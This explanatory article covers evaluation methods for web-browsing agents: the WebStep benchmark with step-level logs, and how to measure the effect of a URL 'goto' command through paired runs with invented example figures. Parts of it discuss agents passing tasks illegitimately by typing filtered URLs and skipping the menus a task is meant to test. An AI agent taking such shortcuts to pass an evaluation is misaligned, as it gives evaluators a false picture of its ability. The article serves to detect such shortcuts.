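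Reviewing each step by hand is slow. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues introduce WebStep, a benchmark that reviews steps automatically. It has 1,800 tasks on 10 self-hosted sites modelled on services such as Gmail and Airbnb. Each site runs on an explicit model of its possible states. When an agent clicks something, this model works out the new state and redraws the page, so the log records events such as opening a particular repository, as well as mouse coordinates.

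This reveals differences between agents with nearly the same score:

| Agent | Tasks passed | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31.4% | 43.6% | 55.7% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% | 35.0 |

UI-TARS was slightly better at finding the item but worse at completing the task. Chung and colleagues also record which kinds of action each agent used, compared with a shortest solution. On the housing site, OpenAI's agent took the required final action 23.7 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5, but used the filters 15.6 points less often. This kind of detail would help a designer worried about constructed URLs, because an agent that set its filters in the URL should appear in the results as never having used the filter controls.

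WebStep's agents click, type and scroll, and Chung and colleagues list the lack of direct URL navigation among its limitations. To add URL navigation, they would have to decide how the log should record a page load that changes several filters at once.

WebStep's decoys would limit shortcuts even if `goto` were available. In many tasks, these decoys match the target on the list page and differ only in a detail, such as the seller, that appears after the agent opens the item. A filtered URL can narrow the list, but the agent still has to open items and compare them.

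WebStep has drawbacks too. Its sites contain synthetic data and leave out features of live sites, such as personalised content and slow loading. It also passes an agent that reaches the right item with enough information but never takes the final action. This "safe pass" rule is meant to avoid penalising agents for one mechanical slip, but it counts some unfinished tasks as passes.

### Running the tasks with and without `goto`

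A designer can measure how much `goto` matters by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the command, while keeping the model, the rest of the prompt and the other actions the same. Yang and colleagues changed several actions at once, so their results don't show the effect of `goto` alone.

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 50 tasks with `goto` and 31 without it. These figures and the breakdown below are invented:

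| | Passed without `goto` | Failed without `goto` |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with `goto` | 29 | 11 |
| Failed with `goto` | 2 | 8 |

Pairing the runs lets the designer compare each task with itself. The agent passed 11 tasks only with `goto` and two only without it, which accounts for the gap of nine. If `goto` made no difference, a split at least this uneven among 13 tasks would occur about 2% of the time. The designer can also start by reading the trajectories for these 13 tasks.

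The gap of nine doesn't show how many of the 40 passes were illegitimate. Suppose the tasks are meant to test menus, and an audit finds that the agent skipped the relevant menu in 12 of the 40 passes. Five of these might be among the 11 tasks that it failed without `goto`. The other seven would not contribute to the gap, because they would be among the 29 tasks that it passed both times. The agent could use the menu on those seven tasks but typed the URL when `goto` was available.

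In the remaining six of the 11 tasks, `goto` may have helped in ways nobody objects to, such as letting the agent return to the homepage after a wrong turn or saving the few clicks it needed to finish within the step limit. If the benchmark is meant to measure only whether users get the right result, all 12 of the skipped menus may be acceptable, though the gap would still be nine.

Chance also changes which tasks an agent passes. Gan and colleagues compared an agent's results on the same 165 tasks with and without written guidance on procedures. With a limit of 25 steps, the agent passed 57 tasks without the guidance and 63 with it. It passed 20 tasks only with the guidance and 14 only without it, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.392).

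The runs with a limit of 15 steps also give a rough idea of the noise. For 22 of the tasks, no guidance was available, so the two set-ups should have been nearly identical, but one task changed from fail to pass and another from pass to fail. At that rate, four or five of 50 tasks would change between two runs of the same agent. A designer should therefore repeat each condition several times. The step limit should also be high enough that an agent without `goto` can finish by clicking.
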